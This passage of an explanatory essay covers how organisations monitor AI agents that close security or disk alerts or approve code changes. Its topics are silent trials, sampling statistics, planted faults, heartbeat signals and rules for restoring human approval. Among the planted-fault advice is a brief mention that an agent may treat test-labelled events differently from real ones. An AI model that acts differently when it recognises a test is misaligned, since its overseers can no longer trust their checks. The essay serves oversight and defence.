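Measuring how often the agent agrees with people can hide missed problems, just as overall accuracy can. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts*, a security vendor's guide, suggests automatic closing for case types with at least 98% agreement. If only 1% of one type of alert were real, an agent that closed every alert of that type would meet this threshold, so the comparison should count wrong closures separately.

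Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if people see the agent's answer first. Elastic, which sells search and security software, reports that its agents' verdicts matched its analysts' closure reasons 92% of the time, up from 60%. The rate rose after the agents began to receive the instructions for each detection rule and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. This information probably made the agents more accurate, but some of the increase may come from agents imitating analysts or analysts deferring to agents. The analysts could read the verdict before choosing a reason, and a new button let them accept it and close the case in one click.

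Analysts should decide each case before they see the agent's verdict, as Swimlane also recommends. When the two disagree, someone else should settle it by checking the original evidence, such as the disk. Checking only disagreements would miss mistakes that the agent and the analyst both make, so that person should also check a few cases that both would have closed.

A silent trial also protects the agent's reputation. When accuracy was 60%, Elastic's analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries, because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than working the case by hand.

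### Releasing one permission at a time

A cautious approach would let the disk agent add comments to the log first, then send extra alerts, then write a morning summary that staff read alongside the original reports. The agent would start closing alerts last, beginning with one kind. TRM Labs, which makes software for tracing cryptocurrency, lets its agent close 17% of incoming security alerts and passes the rest to people. Salesforce tested its triage agent on past cases, where it agreed with analysts about 95% of the time, and still leaves low-confidence cases to people.

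If a company changes several things at once, it can't tell which one caused the result. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a policy at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. For two weeks, the team tracked which changes reviewers approved without adding anything. It then let an agent approve changes that met six fixed criteria, such as fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no edits to login rules, audit logging or monitoring. A person still clicks to merge each change. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Ona had also changed how it assigned reviewers. Stark doesn't give a count of faulty changes.

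Vercel's team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. This is decent evidence that skipping review did little harm. However, engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so when they had doubts, which would make the unreviewed group safer from the start. Choosing at random which changes still go to a reviewer would avoid this problem.

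Intercom, a customer-service software company, gave its agent broader permission on less evidence. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, AI approved just over 100 changes in a pilot, and none were reverted. The agent now approves more than 19% of all changes in the company's two main codebases without a human reviewer.

### How much a clean sample proves

A pilot with no failures in 100 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for this situation. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

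The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose an engineer checks ten randomly chosen closed alerts a day and finds no error in 300 after a month. If a share p of all closures is wrong, each sampled closure has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

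The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, a limit of 1% allows up to 10 wrong closures a day. The true number may well be lower, but a month of checks that find no errors can't rule out 10 a day, or 300 over the month.

A random sample is even weaker against a rare kind of event that the agent always gets wrong. Suppose one model of disk produces 0.2% of the closed alerts, or two a day, and every one of them is a real fault. Each sampled closure has a 99.8% chance of being something else, so the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is

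0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The engineer would therefore miss the problem 55% of the time, even though the agent had made the same mistake 60 times that month. The engineer would need to check about 1,500 closures to have a 95% chance of catching at least one instance.

Sampling by event type and source finds an error confined to one kind of alert much faster than random sampling does. If the system wrongly closes every alert from one disk model, checking any one of those closures will reveal the error. Suppose the closed alerts fall into 60 groups, with 20 event types from each of three sources. An engineer who would otherwise check 300 closures at random can instead check five from each group. Those five checks will miss the problem only 3% of the time if half the group's closures are wrong, but 59% of the time if 10% are wrong. The company should therefore also keep a smaller random sample to estimate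 the overall error rate.

The groups should come from the raw data, such as the device model, software version and event code. If they came from the agent's own labels, an agent that mistakes failing disks for loose cables would put the disks in the cable group, where they would again be rare. The same method works for log entries labelled "routine".

Two security companies have published their sampling rules. At one of them, Intezer, analysts re-check a random 5% of the alerts that its AI system processes, according to Tevet's *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (2025). With 1,000 closures a day, that comes to 50 checks a day, which would catch at least one of the 60 misread disk alerts in a month about 95% of the time. It takes five times as much labour as ten checks a day.

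An older example from Expel, which runs security monitoring for other companies, shows why the pass mark matters. In *How to measure SOC quality*, Peters and Hencinski (2021) inspect 20 of the about 500 alerts that human analysts handle in a day and allow up to four defects. A day on which 10% of the alerts had defects would then pass about 96% of the time. This may be acceptable for small lapses in procedure, which the team also tracks over time, but not for missed incidents.

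A company can make its checks more reliable by returning the sampled alerts to the normal queue without the agent's verdict. The people who handle them then can't defer to the agent, and they give each sampled alert the same attention as any other.

### Planting known problems

Sampling only covers problems that occur. A serious fault may appear twice a year, so a company that wants to know how the agent handles it has to create one. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor tested the classifier that decides which of its coding agent's actions may run. The team labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' work. The worst cases were too rare in ordinary use, so the team also invented some, such as an agent reading secrets or touching production data.

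They also ran the same case several times. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the instructions were usually too vague. A single test can easily miss this inconsistency. An agent that catches a planted fault 60% of the time will probably pass one test, but has only about an 8% chance of passing five in a row.

Testing only the agent leaves the rest of the alerting path unchecked. Google recommends testing whether the monitored program reports the right values, whether those values trigger the expected alert, and whether the alert reaches the right destination. The destination check is easy to forget because an alert rule may not fire for months or years after someone writes it, and the engineer it names may have left by then.

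For the disk agent, a good test is a copy of an old failure with a new date and disk number. If the text contains the word "test", the agent may treat it differently from a real fault. The organisation should keep its own list of planted events so that someone can remove them from the statistics. It also has to stop other programs from acting on them, because a replacement script could respond to a planted alert by taking a healthy disk out of service.

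Tests should run again whenever the model, its instructions or the log format changes. Google advises teams to monitor the versions of their software and configuration, which makes such changes easier to spot. Ona treats a change of AI model as a material change to its approval policy. The test set may need updating too. When Cursor changed its rules about which actions were risky, it had to relabel its test cases to avoid testing the new classifier against the old rules.

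Some agents also change without a new version. Elastic's agents read recent closures before each verdict, so a month of careless closures could alter what they do next. The company should also run the tests on a schedule for agents like these.

### The alarm that stopped before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American costs range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that an important alarm system had stopped nearly two hours before the failure spread.

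The system belonged to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. It was conventional software that warned control-room staff when equipment changed state or went beyond its limits.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and soon afterwards the alarm and logging software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that tripped briefly, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it |
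| 14:41 | The main server that hosts the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines hits a tree and fails |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:41 | The third line fails for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |

The rest of the system still collected accurate measurements, and the operators could have checked them by hand. They had no reason to, because they took a quiet alarm screen to mean that conditions were normal. When outsiders phoned with signs of trouble, the operators gave more weight to their own out-of-date understanding of the system. One operator dismissed the report of the tripped line as inaccurate or irrelevant.

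NERC, the council that set reliability standards for the industry, notes in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that scores of routine alarms would have printed during those 90 minutes on a typical day. Even with only 40 alarms in 90 minutes, arriving independently, a given 15-minute period would pass without an alarm only about once in 800 times. The silence was strong evidence of a fault, but nobody was assigned to watch for it.

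Several safeguards failed to help. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup server, and a second copy of the same agent used as a backup could fail in the same way. The servers paged the computer staff when they failed, but the staff didn't tell the control room. After the restart, diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

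The Task Force lists four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system, its failure to understand weaknesses in its network, untrimmed trees, and inadequate support from the organisations that oversaw the regional grid. NERC concluded that every cause it identified was necessary, so removing any one could have prevented the blackout. It also objected to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed", because people had decided how to maintain and test the equipment. The alarm failure deprived the operators of the chance to respond in time, though it didn't bring down the lines.

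### A signal whose absence raises an alarm

The Task Force points out that an alarm system can report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's lacked this function. One way to provide it is for the system to send a regular message that it is working, for example every 15 minutes, and for a separate program to raise an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. Nobody has to read the messages that do arrive, so they add nothing to the alert queue.

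The signal has to show that the whole path works. After the restart at FirstEnergy, a message that the program was running would have been true even though the alarms were still frozen. A better test is to insert a harmless reading where the real data enters and wait for the alert at the other end. If FirstEnergy had done this every 15 minutes and allowed five minutes for the alert, someone would have known of the failure by about 14:35, half an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

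The program that waits for the signal should run on a different machine and reach people through a different channel, for example a phone call if alerts normally go to a chat channel. Otherwise, one broken connection could stop both the alerts and the warning that they have stopped. The waiting program can also fail, so someone should occasionally switch off the signal to check that the warning arrives.

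A regular signal is very weak evidence about the agent's judgment, because the agent could pass an easy test every 15 minutes and still close every warning from one disk model.

| Check | Random errors | Systematic errors | Total silence | Drift after a model or format change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running beside people | Yes | Yes, unless people make the same error | Yes, during the trial | Only if the trial is repeated | People keep doing all the work |
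| Random sample | Gives the overall rate | Mostly common ones | No | Slowly, if many labels change | Minutes for each case |
| Sample by type and source | Weakly | Yes, in any group the checker covers | Sometimes, as an empty group | Yes, once a check covers an affected group | Minutes for each case, with more groups |
| Planted events | Only with repeated tests | Yes, for kinds someone thought to plant | Yes, at the next test | Yes, if tests follow each change | Time to write and update the tests |
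| Regular signal | No | No | Within minutes | Only if output stops | Setup and an occasional drill |

### Does checking use up the time saved?

For a large queue, checking an agent's work takes a small part of the time that approving all of it took. Expel's *Performance metrics, part 3* gives four minutes as the typical time to triage a security alert, so 1,000 alerts a day would take about 67 hours of work. The checks below allow ten minutes per case because a reviewer has to go back to the source to catch a wrong closure.

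| Daily task | Cases | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10 | 100 |
| Sample by type and source | 20 | 200 |
| Planted events | 2 | 20 |
| Upkeep of the signal and review of results | – | 20 |
| Total | | 340 |

The checks take less than six hours a day, or 8.5% of the original work, so the company saves about 61 hours a day. At 20 cases a day, the sample by type covers each of the 60 groups five times in 15 days. The initial trial takes more time. If the agent and the analysts disagree on 5% of the alerts, or 50 a day, reviewing each disagreement for ten minutes takes 250 hours over a month. The later savings would make up for that time in just over four days.

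The objection is much stronger for a small team. If the agent closes only 93 alerts a day, as in the earlier triage example, it saves 372 minutes, and the same checks would take all but about half an hour of that. The number of checks depends mostly on how many kinds of event there are, so a shorter queue needs about as many checks. A small team could check less often and accept that errors will last longer, or let the agent sort the queue without closing anything.

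Software can do some of the checking by comparing each severity label in a log with the stored disk reading and passing only the mismatches to a person. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* claims that AI tools can grade every case instead of a sample. That would save a lot of labour, but different models tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI grader may approve the closures that most need a second look. It is safer to keep the random sample and use the AI grader to pick extra cases for people to check.

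### Results that restore approval

A company should decide which results would make it restore human approval before it gets used to the time saved without it. Before its experiment began, Vercel decided to end the trial if engineers reverted more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate, if rollbacks of the live site passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system. The 5.1% limit was generous, at 13 times the revert rate for low-risk changes that people had reviewed, but Vercel also used a stricter limit of 1% when it judged the unreviewed ones.

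For an agent that closes disk alerts, the rules might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent closes a planted serious fault | People approve all closures of that event type from the same day |
| A sampled closure hid a serious fault | The same, and someone reopens similar closures since the last clean check |
| Two wrong closures in a random sample of 300 | People approve every closure |
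| The regular signal is missing for 20 minutes | All alerts go straight to people |
| The model, instructions or log format changes | The agent closes nothing until it passes the planted tests and a new silent trial |

The limit of two errors in 300 is a compromise. If 1% of closures are wrong, the sample will contain at least two errors about 80% of the time. If only 0.1% are wrong, this false alarm will occur about 4% of the time. A limit of one error would catch an agent with the 1% error rate 95% of the time, but it would also stop an agent with the 0.1% rate in about a quarter of samples. A single serious fault should still restore human approval for that event type, because this adds little work and the error may be systematic.

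Public examples of companies that took a permission back are hard to find. Vercel, Intercom and Stark all describe permissions that grew or stayed in place, and a company has little reason to publicise a failed trial. These three accounts are useful descriptions of method but poor evidence of how often such trials fail.

Restoring approval also requires people who can do the work. Reviewing 1,000 alerts a day at four minutes each takes more than eight people, and those who used to do it will probably have other jobs a year after the agent took over. Restoring approval for one event type is much more realistic. For a wider failure, the agent could keep sorting the queue while people start with the most serious alerts, and the company could practise this once or twice a year.

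Problems can still get through after human approval is restored. In Vercel's experiment, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had correctly labelled high risk and a person had reviewed and approved.
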